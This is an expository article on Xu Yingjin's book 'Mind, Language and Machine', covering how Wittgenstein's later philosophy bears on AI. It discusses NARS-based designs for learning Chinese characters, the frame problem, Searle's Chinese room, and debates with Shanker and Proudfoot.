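# Xu Yingjin's "Mind, Language and Machine": Wittgenstein's Later Philosophy Applied to Artificial Intelligence

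## The book of 2013, its author and the ideas it takes from Wittgenstein

*Mind, Language and Machine* (《心智、语言和机器》) is a book in Chinese by Xu Yingjin, a professor of philosophy at Fudan University in Shanghai. It applies the philosophy of Ludwig Wittgenstein (1889–1951) to artificial intelligence. Wittgenstein, an Austrian who taught at Cambridge, asked how words get their meaning, what following a rule involves, and what people take for granted when they reason. AI researchers face much the same problems when they try to make a computer use language or act sensibly in an ordinary room, and Xu thinks they can learn from how Wittgenstein handled these questions.

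### Xu and the book

People's Publishing House published the book in October 2013, according to Fudan University's faculty profile *Yingjin Xu*. The subtitle in the profile describes a dialogue between Wittgensteinian philosophy and the philosophy of AI, but the title also appears with "science" (科学) instead of the second "philosophy" (哲学). Fudan's pages don't include a table of contents, preface or publisher's description, so the articles Xu published around the same time are the best guide to the book's aim and arguments.

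*What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Wittgenstein's On Certainty?* (Xu, 2014) distinguishes two jobs for philosophers of AI. They can ask whether a thinking machine is possible, or they can take a particular way of building AI and work out its philosophical implications. Xu recommends Wittgenstein for the second job. On this plan, an engineer can check a design against standards Wittgenstein supplies without first settling whether machines can think.

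Xu was a Wittgenstein scholar before he turned to AI. He studied at Fudan University until he received his doctorate in 2004, with an exchange year in Rome, and was a postdoctoral researcher at the University of Notre Dame in 2007–08, according to Fudan's Chinese-language page *徐英瑾* (2022). His dissertation covered the years around 1930, when Wittgenstein was moving from the *Tractatus*, his early book on logic and language, towards his later work. It won a national prize for doctoral dissertations in 2006. Xu became a full professor in September 2013, a month before the book appeared, and that autumn he began funded projects on natural language processing and the philosophy of machine translation. By then he was also working with Pei Wang, the computer scientist who designed NARS, a reasoning program that learns from experience.

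### What Xu takes from Wittgenstein

The ideas come from two of Wittgenstein's late works, *Philosophical Investigations* and *On Certainty* (his last notebooks), both published after his death. In both, he usually describes a small scene and lets the reader see what is wrong with a tempting thought about it, rather than stating a theory.

*Philosophical Investigations* begins with a natural picture of language in which every word names a thing and learning to speak means learning the names. Wittgenstein counters it with the example of a building site (§2). A builder works with blocks, pillars, slabs and beams, and his assistant passes them to him in the order he needs them. Their whole language consists of the words for these four stones. When the builder calls "Slab!", the assistant brings the stone he has learned to bring at that call. Nakatani (中谷, 1991), in *『哲学探究』のウィトゲンシュタイン*, a Japanese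 study of the book, leaves the four German words untranslated to make the point easier to grasp. A Japanese reader then has to gather what a *Platte* is from what the two men do with it. Wittgenstein uses the term "language game" for the words together with the activity they belong to (§7). He writes that, for a large class of cases, the meaning of a word is its use in the language (§43).

Wittgenstein's example of the building site can both encourage and discourage an engineer. The assistant shows his understanding by what he fetches, and Wittgenstein needs no hidden mental process to explain it. But the fetching makes sense only on a site, in the course of a job, between people with the same training. Penco (2024), in *Wittgenstein, Contexts, and Artificial Intelligence*, argues that Wittgenstein limited this dependence on surroundings to particular language games and never made a word's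 meaning depend on the whole of a language. That is a caution for Xu, who describes his own account of word meaning as nearly holistic, since it lets a word's meaning depend on its links with other words across a network.

Wittgenstein illustrates rule-following with a pupil who is learning to write out series of numbers (§185). At the order "+2" the pupil writes 2, 4, 6, 8, and the teacher checks his work up to 1000. When the teacher asks him to continue, he writes 1000, 1004, 1008, 1012. The teacher tells him he has made a mistake, but he replies that he went on in the same way. In a sense he can defend this, because the rule "add 2 below 1000, and add 4 from there to 2000" gives the same numbers as "add 2" at every step he has practised. The teacher can add an explanation, but the pupil may take that in an unexpected way too. It then seems that any continuation fits the rule on some interpretation,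 in which case "correct" no longer means anything (§201).

Wittgenstein avoids the problem by denying that following a rule always means interpreting it. Child (2024), in *Following According to a Rule Is FUNDAMENTAL to Our Language-Game*, explains this with Wittgenstein's example of a signpost (§198). If a walker could follow the signpost only by interpreting it, that interpretation would itself need interpreting, and so on without end. Walkers simply go the way it points, because there is a custom of using signposts (§199). So the rule does settle what to do, and training in a common practice lets people grasp it. A programmer who tried to specify how to use every rule by writing another rule would start the same regress.

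Scholars disagree over how much of language Wittgenstein thought was governed by rules. Kathrin Glüer and Åsa Wikforss hold that in his mature work he kept only an analogy between meaning and rules, and that use, not rules, determines what a word means. Child replies that use and rules go together, as in chess, where the rules make the game what it is and are its rules because people play that way. He also points to a remark of 1944 in which Wittgenstein still describes rules of inference as giving logical signs their meaning. The remark makes it hard to believe that Wittgenstein had dropped the idea by then, at least for logic. The dispute matters less for AI than it may seem, since both sides deny that written interpretations could determine what a word means.

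Xu Yingjin applies the idea to a dictionary, *Shuowen Jiezi*, completed around the year 121, in which the scholar Xu Shen set out how Chinese characters are composed. In *如何让电脑真正懂汉语？* ("How can a computer really understand Chinese?"), Xu Yingjin (徐, 2012) says that earlier writers followed tacit rules of composition without any public sample to check themselves against, so each could interpret the rules privately. Conversation settled most differences on the spot, but some remained each time, and over centuries these grew into barriers between groups of speakers. The dictionary made the rules easier to follow by giving everyone a common standard. The story illustrates well why rules need something public, but it relies rather heavily on the written record. Dictionary entries are also signs, which a reader could misapply just as the pupil does, and they guide only people who already share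 a way of consulting them.

Wittgenstein illustrates family resemblance with a list of games (§§66–67), including board games, card games, ball games and a child throwing a ball at a wall, and challenges the reader to find something common to them all. Many have winners, but the child's game has none. Many need skill, but chess and tennis need different kinds. Overlapping similarities hold the category together, much as some members of a family share a build and others share the same eyes or gait.

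Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI, cited family resemblance in 1974 when he introduced frames, which are stored descriptions of typical situations. In Penco's example, a frame for "chair" has four legs as a default, which can be revised for a three-legged chair. Family resemblance has a similar role in Xu's 2012 paper, where his system compares sketches of several objects of one kind, finds the family resemblance among them and forms a prototype, a typical case that stands for the category. This step has some basis in Wittgenstein's texts, since Penco finds talk of prototypes in the *Blue Book*. But Xu's example of a family resemblance is a similar topological structure in the sketches, roughly a common layout of parts. If every bird in a set of sketches has that layout, the layout comes close to the single shared property that Wittgenstein could not find in games.

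The private language argument is about words for sensations. Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary of a certain sensation and writes "S" on each day he has it (§258). The man cannot define "S" in other words, so he tries to fix its meaning by concentrating on the feeling as he writes the sign. When he writes "S" again a week later, he has only his impression that the feeling is the same to tell him whether he is using the sign correctly. Whatever seems right to him will be right, so it makes no sense to talk about "right" here. Wittgenstein rejects the idea that a word could get its meaning from an inner object that only one person can know. He does not deny that people have sensations or that they talk about them.

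Xu applies this to computer memory. A program could invent a label for an unfamiliar object and attach it to its own stored image of the object. Xu identifies this with the private language Wittgenstein criticised, and objects that it leaves the link between sign and thing arbitrary and unstable. His objection is sensible as engineering advice, but the parallel with the diary is loose, because an engineer can open the file and look at the stored image, while nobody else could check the diarist's "S". He needs only the weaker point that a label is useless for communication until other speakers can correct its use.

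The image that Xu turned most directly into a test for AI comes from *On Certainty*, where Wittgenstein discusses statements such as "I have two hands". Normally nobody checks this, and it is hard to say what evidence would make it more certain, but a patient might look after an accident. Wittgenstein compares thought to a river (§§96–99). Statements that people test and revise are the moving water, and statements they take for granted are the bed that guides it. The bank is partly hard rock, which hardly changes, and partly sand, which the water washes away in one place and deposits in another. The same sentence can be something to test at one time and a rule for testing at another. *On Certainty* thus leaves room for conceptual change, which *River bed of Thoughts* (2023), an article in the philosophy of education, takes to be central to the metaphor.

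Philosophers usually distinguish analytic statements, which are true by virtue of meaning, from empirical ones, which are tested against experience. Xu reads Wittgenstein's river image as advice to draw that line afresh for each practical context. He concludes that an AI system should not represent large numbers of truisms while it reasons, because doing so would make it neither compact nor fast. A robot sent to fetch a cup, for example, should not have to work through the facts that the kitchen still exists, that cups do not melt and that opening a door leaves the walls where they were. AI researchers use the term "frame problem" for the difficulty of leaving such facts aside without first checking each one, and Xu and Wang had published a joint paper on it in 2012. An earlier remark in *On Certainty* (§27) supports Xu's case by saying that people recognise normal circumstances but cannot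 describe them precisely. If so, no designer can list them all in advance. However, the hard rock in the river image limits Xu's reading, since Wittgenstein does not suggest that everything is open to revision at any moment.

### AI around 2013

Xu's 2014 article examines three approaches to AI. Symbolic AI stores knowledge as explicit statements and reasons over them by formal rules. To cope with the frame problem, some of its logicians added a "common sense law of inertia", which lets a program assume that a fact persists unless something changes it. A Bayesian network is a graph whose nodes stand for events and whose arrows carry probabilities. If arrows run from rain and a sprinkler to wet grass, a program that detects wet grass can compute how likely each cause has become. The graph reduces the work because each event needs a table of probabilities only for its direct causes, and the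 probability of a whole situation is the product of the entries that apply. Connectionism builds artificial neural networks, which contain no written statements, only layers of simple units whose connections are adjusted by training on examples. It was gaining ground fast after a deep network won the 2012 ImageNet contest in image recognition by a wide margin, though the large language models that now dominate the field were still years off.

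Xu already had doubts about two of these approaches, symbolic AI and neural networks, in 2012. His example of the symbolic approach was HowNet (知网), a hand-built database that defines Chinese words through basic categories such as thing, part, attribute and event. Xu argued that a fixed stock of whole words cannot keep up with speakers of Chinese, who constantly take old words apart and recombine the pieces, as when they turned 坑人 (to cheat someone) into the slang 坑爹. Neural networks seemed to him to start too far below the level of meaning. He did not think this counted against the view of meaning behind them, which places a word's meaning inside the system, and he wanted to pursue that view at a higher level.

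### Wittgenstein's reputation as an opponent

Wittgenstein was an unusual choice of ally. *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?* (Xu, 2016) concedes at the outset that he is "widely viewed as a potential critic" of the belief that a programmed machine could be really intelligent. He died in 1951, five years before the Dartmouth meeting that launched AI as a field. But he knew Alan Turing, who attended his lectures on mathematics in 1939, and he left several remarks on whether machines think. In the early 1930s he treated the idea that they do as a confusion of categories, like giving a colour to a number. In the *Investigations* he says that people call only a human being, and what is like one, a thinking thing (§360), which many readers took as a denial that machines think.

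Later critics of AI used Wittgenstein's ideas. Hubert Dreyfus, the best known of them, argued that programmers could not put into a machine what understanding requires. His argument used Wittgenstein's notion of a form of life, the shared way of living in which a language has its place. Stuart Shanker made the fullest case in *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI* (1998), whose publisher refers to Wittgenstein's "controversial attack" on the subject.

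Wittgenstein's own remarks are less one-sided. Penco, who thinks Wittgenstein and AI are compatible, points out that Wittgenstein describes thinking in the *Blue Book* as the activity of operating with signs, and says in the *Investigations* that the human body comes as close as possible to being a machine (§359). Wittgenstein also notes that people say dolls and ghosts think, so "like a human being" is a flexible condition. Penco's survey of the literature names nearly twice as many friendly readers as hostile ones, but most of the friendly ones wrote after 2013, when Xu's book came out. Xu had only a few predecessors among Wittgensteinians who wanted to help AI researchers, including Klaus Obermeier in 1983 and Penco himself in 2012.

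## The 2012 papers: a machine that learns the meanings of words from experience

In 2012, the year before the book appeared, Xu published two papers about the kind of AI he favours. He wrote one with Pei Wang, for the journal *Synthese*, about the frame problem. The other is the long Chinese paper on characters, which sketches a program that would learn to read Chinese. The designs in both papers run on NARS.

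### The frame problem

The frame problem began as a difficulty in describing actions in logic. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem*, a programmer writes two rules: an object has a colour after someone paints it that colour, and it is in a place after someone moves it there. A red object is in the house. A robot paints it blue and then moves it to the garden. Anyone would conclude that the object in the garden is blue, but a program can derive from these rules only that the object is in the garden, because the rules leave open whether moving it changed its colour.

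The programmer can add "frame axioms", which state what an action doesn't change. Two are enough here, since moving doesn't affect colour and painting doesn't affect position. But M actions and N properties make M × N pairs, and nearly every pair needs an axiom because most actions don't change most properties. If a household robot has 100 actions and 1,000 properties, and each action changes five properties, the programmer has to write 100 × (1,000 − 5) = 99,500 frame axioms.

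Logicians have more or less solved this version with the law of inertia, the default assumption that things stay as they are. Philosophers kept the name for a wider question, which is how a reasoner with many beliefs can tell which of them matter. Suppose a robot takes a cup out of a cupboard. It matters that the robot can now fill the cup if it is making tea, and that the shelf where the cup stood is now clear if it is cleaning the cupboard. A programmer could write rules about what is relevant to each job, but the robot would then need to recognise the job, and to do that it would have to pick out the relevant features. Dreyfus saw an infinite regress here, much like the one Wittgenstein found in the idea that a walker must interpret a signpost.

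Xu and Wang treat relevance as inferential links among the beliefs a reasoner has acquired. These links help the reasoner find information and act when it has too little knowledge and time. They reject relevance logic, description logic and Bayesian methods because these approaches don't adequately account for these limits.

Relevance logic accepts "if A, then B" only when A has something to do with B. In the Chinese paper, Xu objects that it needs complicated metaphysical assumptions about possible worlds to express this connection. Description logic arranges concepts in a hierarchy of formal definitions. Ya-Min Chou and Chu-Ren Huang applied it to Chinese characters in *汉字知识的形式表达* (2013), recording their shapes, sounds, meanings and history in a form that other programs can share. That is useful for a reference work, but the designer has to settle the categories beforehand. Xu had the same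 complaint about HowNet.

Bayesian methods give each belief a probability and update it as evidence comes in. In the 1993 paper *Belief Revision in Probability Theory*, Wang objects that two beliefs with the same success rate can rest on very different amounts of evidence, and that new evidence should more easily shift the one that rests on less. A Bayesian can meet this objection by storing a distribution over possible rates, which narrows as evidence accumulates. Xu and Wang's argument from limited knowledge and time is stronger, because a Bayesian reasoner must start with prior probabilities and may have no good basis for choosing them.

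### How NARS works

Wang designed NARS to reason even though it never has enough knowledge or time. "Non-axiomatic" means that it can revise anything it learns from experience. Its knowledge consists of terms and the links between them. A term can be a word, a character, part of a character or an image. The basic link, written "→", means roughly "is a kind of" or "belongs to". It is transitive, so if raven → bird and bird → animal, then raven → animal.

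Xu explains meaning in NARS with a small network in which raven → bird, eagle → bird, bird → animal and bird → fly, where "fly" covers whatever flies. If V is the vocabulary the system has at the moment, then for any term T:

- intension of T = {x | x ∈ V and T → x}
- extension of T = {x | x ∈ V and x → T}

The intension of "bird" is therefore {animal, fly}, the more general terms, and its extension is {raven, eagle}, the examples. Together they make up the meaning of "bird", so nobody has to write a definition in advance. If the system later learns that penguin → bird, the extension grows and the meaning changes a little.

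Links also differ in strength. In his lecture notes for Temple University's *Artificial General Intelligence*, Wang counts evidence by comparing extensions and intensions. Each kind of bird that flies is evidence for "bird → fly", and each kind that doesn't is evidence against it. Shared properties also count as evidence. If flying things have wings, the fact that birds have wings too supports "bird → fly".

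NARS turns this evidence into two numbers. If n pieces of evidence bear on a statement and m of them support it, its frequency is m/n and its confidence is n/(n + k). The constant k was 2 in the 1993 version. If a system has met ten kinds of bird, nine of which fly, "Bird → fly" has a frequency of 0.9 and a confidence of 10/12, or about 0.83. With 90 flying kinds out of 100, the frequency is still 0.9 but the confidence is 100/102, or about 0.98. Two more flightless kinds would lower the frequency to 9/12 = 0.75 in the small sample, but only to 90/102, or about 0.88, in the large one.

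NARS can also generalise from a single case. From "raven → fly" and "raven → bird" it infers "bird → fly", though with a confidence of at most 1/3 when k is 2, because ravens supply at most one piece of evidence. The conclusion has the same frequency as "raven → fly". *PLN and NARS Often Yield Similar strength × confidence* (2024), which compares NARS with PLN, a rival logic based on probability, points out that no statistical method would give this formula. A statistician would want to know how common birds and flying things are, and NARS doesn't use such figures. When the figures are highly uncertain, the two logics often give similar products of frequency and confidence, so NARS is probably at the greatest disadvantage where good statistics exist.

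NARS is supposed to handle relevance through its basic inferences, which combine statements that share a term. A robot holding a cup can therefore start from what it has linked to "cup" and ignore the rest of its memory. Xu makes a similar point with the rule that whatever is glutinous rice is rice. He says a program using predicate logic has to check whether each object in its knowledge base is glutinous rice, while NARS looks only at the terms already in the extension of "glutinous rice".

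This does save time, but a good index would also make the search quick. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a search engine can find every page that mentions both bananas and mandolins in a fraction of a second. That doesn't explain how a reasoner could know that bananas and mandolins matter to its problem. NARS relies on past experience, so a robot that has often found spoons in cups will think of the spoon. But Jerry Fodor, who pressed the wider frame problem hardest, argued that anything could turn out to be relevant, including things that have never mattered before, and past links are a poor guide to those. Xu and Wang can reply that people miss such things too. That may be good enough for an engineer, but it doesn't explain how people so often recognize what is relevant.

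### The reply to Searle

The main target of the Chinese paper is John Searle's Chinese room, a thought experiment from 1980. A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with a rule book. People pass in questions in Chinese, and he matches the shapes of the characters to the rules and hands back sensible answers. He seems to understand Chinese but doesn't. Searle concluded that running a program can't give a computer understanding either, because a program only manipulates symbols by their form and has no access to their meaning.

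Xu replies that Searle assumes semantic externalism, the view that a symbol gets its meaning from its relation to something outside the system. Searle also assumes a sharp division between syntax and meaning, and Xu rejects both assumptions. He cites the philosopher Paul Churchland, who identified the meaning of an internal representation with its position in a conceptual space abstracted from the activity of a neural network. In Xu's version, "bird" gets its meaning from its place among other terms.

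Searle could obviously reply that the man in the room could trace all the links around 鸟 by hand and still not know that it means "bird". In a 1998 paper, Wang described the experience of NARS as a stream of sentences in its own formal language, which is close to what the man receives. Xu does better by allowing images as terms, so that some chains of links end in something the system has seen. But Searle had already considered adding a camera, and said that its signals would reach the man as more symbols. Xu describes an image as a complex data structure, and in a footnote he leaves aside the objection that this misses what experience feels like. He is right that Searle's argument needs a theory of meaning that people can reject, but he gives less reason to accept his own theory, which also fits poorly with Wittgenstein's emphasis on shared use.

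### Why Xu starts from characters

Xu thinks neural networks start at too low a level and programs built on words at too high a one. He argues that in European languages, a word's meaning and its grammatical role are already separate before a program processes the word. In Chinese, verbs hardly inflect, the border between word and phrase is vague, and a single character can have its own meaning. Xu blames the neglect of characters on a tradition that began in 1898, when Ma Jianzhong published a Chinese grammar modelled on Latin.

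There is also a practical argument for using characters, since about 3,500 are in common use, compared with several hundred thousand words and phrases. A system that knew the characters and how they combine could guess a new word's meaning from its characters, as a human reader does. The guess will often be wrong. For example, 东西, literally "east-west", means "thing". Xu allows for this by letting the system store some words whole.

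For the ways of combining he goes back to Xu Shen's dictionary, which sorts characters under six principles. Xu gives each of them a counterpart in NARS:

| Principle | Xu Shen's examples | Counterpart in NARS |
|---|---|---|
| Picture of a thing (象形) | 日 sun, 月 moon | A term with images of the thing as its examples |
| Indication (指事) | 上 above, 下 below | A value of one attribute |
| Joined meanings (会意) | 武 martial, 信 trust | The product of the parts' meanings |
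| Meaning plus sound (形声) | 江 and 河, both "river" | The same product, with a link to a pronunciation |
| Derived character (转注) | 考 and 老, both "old" | A new term that shares its source's links, apart from sound |
| Borrowed character (假借) | 令 order, 长 long | A separate internal term for each meaning of the sign |

### Bird, high and martial

The character 鸟 (bird) is a picture. The dictionary mentions the bird's long tail and the shape of its feet, and a line in the *Book of Songs* describes a bird flying high. Xu's system starts with two images of birds and the characters 鸟 and 飞 (fly). The images form the extension of 鸟, and 飞 is its intension. The system also compares the outline of 鸟 with the typical outline of a bird, and uses the likeness as another link between the character and birds. Xu thinks alphabetic writing lacks this advantage, because the letters "bird" don't look like a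 bird. However, by the figures he cites, only 364 of the dictionary's 9,353 characters (3.89%) are pictures, and many of those have lost the likeness over the centuries.

高 (high) is harder, because no one can draw height itself. The old character looks like a tall terrace, so the system might take it for a picture of one. Suppose it then learns two statements, "terrace → high" and "mountain → high". Neither the character nor a terrace looks like a mountain, so the system rejects the hypothesis that 高 is a picture. It compares its sketches of the terrace and the mountain by colour, shape and size, finds similar values for the distance from top to bottom, and concludes that 高 refers to this distance.

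Xu admits that the method is inefficient and that a system with little knowledge could easily make the wrong connection. Terraces and mountains are large and stay in one place as well as being high, so two examples leave several meanings open, much as the pupil's practice up to 1000 fitted more than one rule. People also call something high or tall in comparison with other things of its kind, and Xu's attribute slots have no place for that comparison. A mountain is far taller than a terrace, for example, and a tall child is shorter than either. Wang's group later worked on such relatively defined concepts, and *Selected Papers of Pei Wang* lists a 2023 paper on comparative reasoning that covers them.

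武 (martial) combines 止 (stop) with 戈 (halberd), and Xu Shen took it to mean stopping war. Xu Yingjin combines the parts with the Cartesian product, which pairs every member of one set with every member of another. The extension of 武 consists of all pairs with one member from the extension of 止 and one from that of 戈. Its intension pairs their properties in the same way, so three properties of 止 and four of 戈 would give 12 pairs. A compound also keeps the links of its parts, so a character that contains 鸟 (bird) inherits the link to "fly".

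The product grows quickly, but Xu expects experience to narrow it down. A worse problem is that it omits how the parts are related. "Stop" and "halberd" give the same pairs whether someone stops the halberd or the halberd stops someone. Xu knows that these relations differ between characters, but he thinks they vary too much to classify and prefers to treat all compounds alike. The system therefore needs more examples to learn what it was supposed to work out from the parts. Inherited links can also mislead it, since 鸵 (ostrich) contains 鸟 (bird) but ostriches can't fly.

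The dictionary isn't always a reliable source either. Many specialists in early writing now read 止 in this character as a foot, so that 武 shows someone marching with a halberd. Li Shoukui, in *古文字视野下的《说文解字》* (2022), describes how the discovery of older inscriptions divided opinion on Xu Shen, with some scholars condemning his absurdities and others praising his subtlety. Xu Yingjin's system could correct a wrong origin by learning how people use the character now, but it would then be getting the meaning from present use, with the ancient explanation as only a first guess.

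### From characters to words

The second half of Xu's paper extends the method to compound words. For 黄金 (gold, literally "yellow gold"), Xu pools the intensions of 黄 and 金 and intersects their extensions, since the word covers only things that are both yellow and gold. For 笔墨 (pen and ink), he intersects the intensions and pools the extensions.

Verbs take more work to learn. The system learns 吃 (eat) from sentences about people eating rice and sheep eating grass. It already classifies people as primates and animals, sheep as hoofed animals, and rice and grass as plants. The pair (animal, plant) comes up in both cases, so the system adopts it as the main meaning of 吃. It can revise this meaning if it is later given a sentence about people eating pigs.

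The learning step is sensible, but the formulas that follow don't work as written. To get the intension of 吃饭 (eat rice), Xu intersects {(animal, plant)} with {plant} and obtains {(animal, plant)}. The intersection is empty, because a pair is not identical to one of its members. A programmer would have to find another operation. Running the design would probably have exposed the mistake, but the paper is a sketch and reports no program or test.

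### Where Wittgenstein comes in

Xu follows Wittgenstein in treating the dictionary as a public standard for following rules, and he combines this view with Saul Kripke's idea that a name gets its reference from an original act of naming. On Xu's reading, Xu Shen thought that the legendary inventors of writing gave characters their authority in the same way, although later writers could extend the old meanings. Xu departs somewhat from Wittgenstein here, because Wittgenstein's signpost needs only a custom of following it, not an inventor with authority.

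Xu rejects private labels for unfamiliar objects. He prefers to store a description in known terms, a compound of known terms, or a sign that copies the object's shape. At the end, he returns to Wittgenstein's criticism of private language and asks whether Narsese, the formal language of NARS, is a "language of thought", Fodor's term for an inborn inner code. Xu says it isn't, because its terms come from public language and don't refer to objects that only the system could know. He even expects a system that has mastered Chinese to use Chinese as its inner language when it learns English.

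Xu doesn't present the paper as a chapter of the coming book, so the design is best treated as his position in 2012. But his interest in linking it to Wittgenstein was already clear from the bibliography, which lists a 2011 article on the frame problem "in the eyes of a Wittgensteinian".

### What NARS can do

In *Natural Language Processing by Reasoning and Learning* (2013), Wang proposed that NARS should handle language with the same mechanism it uses for everything else, and he had partly implemented the idea. The practical uses of NARS have been outside language processing. Wang lists projects with Cisco, including one that detects anomalies in city data, and a driver collision warning project at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory. These projects combined NARS with other techniques, so they are weak evidence of what it could do alone. The underlying logic is still developing, and Wang's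 book on it had a second edition in 2025. *DriftScript* (2026) provides a language for programming NARS agents that covers eight of the logic's nine levels, leaving out self-monitoring.

*From Natural Language to Executable Narsese* (Gabriel and Wang, 2026) is the most direct recent test of reasoning. Gabriel and Wang took English logic problems that already had formal versions, translated the formal versions into Narsese and ran them. In one problem, Jasiah values creativity and loves drawings, and anyone who does both is artistic. The question is whether Jasiah is not innovative. The right answer is "uncertain", because nothing connects these facts with being innovative.

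Gabriel and Wang collected 1,000 such problems, 300 of which need six to nine steps of reasoning. But they kept a problem only if NARS gave the expected answer, so the collection can't show how often NARS succeeds. They also treated a failure to answer as a judgment of "uncertain", so a search that found nothing in time could be counted as correct.

They plan to have a large language model translate the English into formal statements for NARS to reason about. Xu Yingjin had wanted NARS itself to learn the language. Their plan makes sense today, because language models are far better at reading than anything built on NARS. Xu Chao and Zhou Beihai, in *Symbolism and Connectionism*, conclude that such models have overtaken symbolic methods even in commonsense reasoning, where symbolic AI had long dominated.

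Xu Yingjin has remained critical of systems trained on masses of text. In *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?*, Xu and Chen complain that these systems "exploit" human intelligence and can't deal flexibly with metaphor, irony and puns. Current models handle all three well enough that the second complaint is hard to defend. They still depend on what people have written, but the 2012 design would too, since it starts from dictionary definitions and examples that people have labelled.

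## From 2013 to 2017: why Wittgenstein does not rule out AI, and which AI he would fault

The 2012 design would be pointless if Wittgenstein had shown that no machine can follow a rule or mean anything by a word. Two of his interpreters come close to that view. Stuart Shanker argues that a machine doesn't calculate merely by running through its steps, and Diane Proudfoot argues that AI repeats Descartes's picture of thought as a process hidden inside the thinker. Xu replied to Shanker in 2016 and to both in 2017.

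### Shanker on calculation

In 1936 Turing introduced his computing machines by comparing them with a person working out a number on paper. He divided the person's work into very simple steps, such as changing one symbol or looking at a nearby square. The symbols in view and the person's "state of mind" determine each step, so a machine with one internal setting for each state of mind can do the same work.

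Wittgenstein later remarked that these machines "are humans who calculate". In *Wittgenstein's Remarks on the Foundations of AI*, Shanker takes this as a criticism that Turing's description omits the standard of right and wrong by which people calculate. Wittgenstein imagines a calculating machine that came into existence by accident and produces the product of 25 and 20 when an animal walks over its keys. Shanker thinks this becomes mathematics only through how people use the result elsewhere. If someone owns 25 shares priced at $20, for example, people conclude that the holding is worth $500 without counting it out to check. Without such uses, "25 × 20 = 500" is only a pattern that could as well decorate wallpaper.

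Penco sums up Shanker's point as the difference between mechanically following a rule and following a mechanical rule. A clerk who adds up a column while thinking about lunch follows a rule mechanically, but unlike a set of gears, he can still say what he was doing and correct a mistake.

Shanker also charges that AI depends on psychologism, which treats logic as a description of mental processes. People often conclude from a wet street that it has rained, forgetting that someone may have washed the street. A description of how they think would include this habit along with their sound inferences, without marking it as a mistake. A program that copied their thinking would have the same defect.

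In 2016 Xu set out to refute Shanker's case on both points, as well as its use of Wittgenstein's own statements. By Penco's account, he replied that Shanker's criticism applies to older AI but not to connectionist systems, which are far from psychologism. This is a fair answer to the second charge, since engineers who train a network to read handwriting don't copy anyone's mental steps. It answers the first less well, because a network that has learned "+2" from examples up to 1000 could continue with 1002 or 1004, and both fit the examples. The reply is also a little awkward for Xu, who had rejected neural networks for his own design.

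Shanker's account of Turing is also doubtful. He holds that Turing thought his 1936 work entailed that the mind is a machine. Proudfoot and Copeland, in *Turing, Wittgenstein and the Science of the Mind*, object that this doesn't follow and that Turing didn't think it did. Turing's thesis was that a Turing machine can do whatever a step-by-step procedure can do. Whether the brain works by such a procedure is an empirical question, and Turing proved in the same 1936 paper that there are sequences of 0s and 1s that no Turing machine can produce. Wittgenstein was also less hostile to machines than Shanker suggests. *Wittgenstein and Turing on AI* (2025) rejects the common view of him as an opponent of AI and points out that he called a player piano a reading machine, because it translates the holes in a roll into sounds. But Shanker's argument about standards doesn't depend on what the two men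 thought of each other.

### What supervenience leaves open

Xu (2017), in *Wittgenstein, Phenomenology and Cognitive Linguistics*, accepts that Wittgenstein criticised Turing for replacing meaningful rules with meaningless sub-rules. He answers that cognitive science now rests on functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role, not by what it is made of. According to Xu, functionalists hold that meaningful rules supervene on mechanical steps without reducing to them. For example, a chess program may protect its queen although none of its steps is called "protect the queen", and a rival program could do the same with different code. But two programs that run exactly the same steps in every position can't differ in strategy. Xu suggests that Wittgenstein rejected only the reduction of language to a Turing machine's steps, and could have accepted that language supervenes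 on them.

Xu means what the philosopher Jaegwon Kim defined as weak supervenience. If B stands for the mechanical properties and M for the meaningful ones, the definition is:

- For any possible world w and any x and y in w, if x and y have the same B-properties, they have the same M-properties.

Wittgenstein's accidental calculator is a problem even for this modest claim. Suppose an accountant has an identical machine and presses the same keys. Both machines go through the same steps, but if Shanker is right, only the accountant's takes part in a calculation. The machines would then differ in their M-properties despite having the same B-properties. Xu could avoid this by adding the surroundings to B, including the people who use the machine and correct its results. Wittgenstein would probably prefer that version, but then studying the steps inside a machine could not show whether it calculates.

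Supervenience also leaves open what makes a use correct. Wright (2007) asks what kind of fact could already require a certain response in a situation that nobody has yet considered. Past behaviour can't settle this, because, as Long points out, any finite sequence can continue in infinitely many ways, each fitting a different rule. The mechanism can't settle it either. A worn calculator that gives 510 for 25 × 20 obeys the laws of physics just as a new one does, and people call it faulty because they already have a standard for multiplication. Similarly, the pupil who writes 1004 has a brain state underlying his understanding of "+2", just as his teacher does.

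Xu's best defence is that people's neurons don't contain a standard of arithmetic either. Children learn to add because others train and correct them. Shanker would then have to explain why nobody could train a machine in the same way. Penco mentions an earlier suggestion that people may come to include robots in their form of life. Shanker could rightly reply that a pocket calculator doesn't take part in any practice of giving reasons and correcting mistakes, but this doesn't count against every possible machine. So Xu is probably right that Wittgenstein doesn't rule out AI, though the reason is training and shared practice more than supervenience.

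### Proudfoot and the four senses of "internal"

Cognitive scientists say they have replaced the soul that knows itself by introspection with a computing mechanism in the brain. In *On Wittgenstein on Cognitive Science*, Proudfoot (1997) argues that the new picture is strikingly like the old one, and that much of Wittgenstein's criticism therefore applies to both. She accepts ordinary talk of mental processes, as Wittgenstein did (§308), but objects to the theory that thinking must consist of an inner process.

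Xu agrees that Wittgenstein rejected this theory, but he denies that AI researchers share Descartes's version of it. He quotes Proudfoot's remark that AI researchers have often claimed to be able to build systems whose thinking is separate from "any bodily activity", such as walking or handling things. He calls this a straw man, because every program needs hardware and AI researchers count the hardware as a body. This misses her point, since a computer in a rack has hardware but doesn't walk or handle anything. Xu partly concedes this when he says that she could more plausibly have criticised AI for neglecting sensors and navigation. In a 2018 article in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, he went further and argued that some Japanese expressions depend on the speaker's bodily situation, and that mainstream language programs have trouble capturing this dependence.

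His main reply is that "internal" has four senses, which he thinks Proudfoot runs together:

| Sense | What is internal | AI, according to Xu | Wittgenstein, according to Xu |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ontological | Something open to introspection that has no place in space | Researchers reject this | Rejects it |
| Epistemological | Whatever the thinker can find by introspection to justify a belief | Symbolic systems come close; networks depend on outsiders to choose training examples | Rejects it |
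| Semantic | Meanings in the head | Symbolic systems get meanings from programmers; networks have them in an internal space | Rejects it |
| Cognitive | Processing in the head | Hardly anyone accepts this strictly | Probably rejects it |

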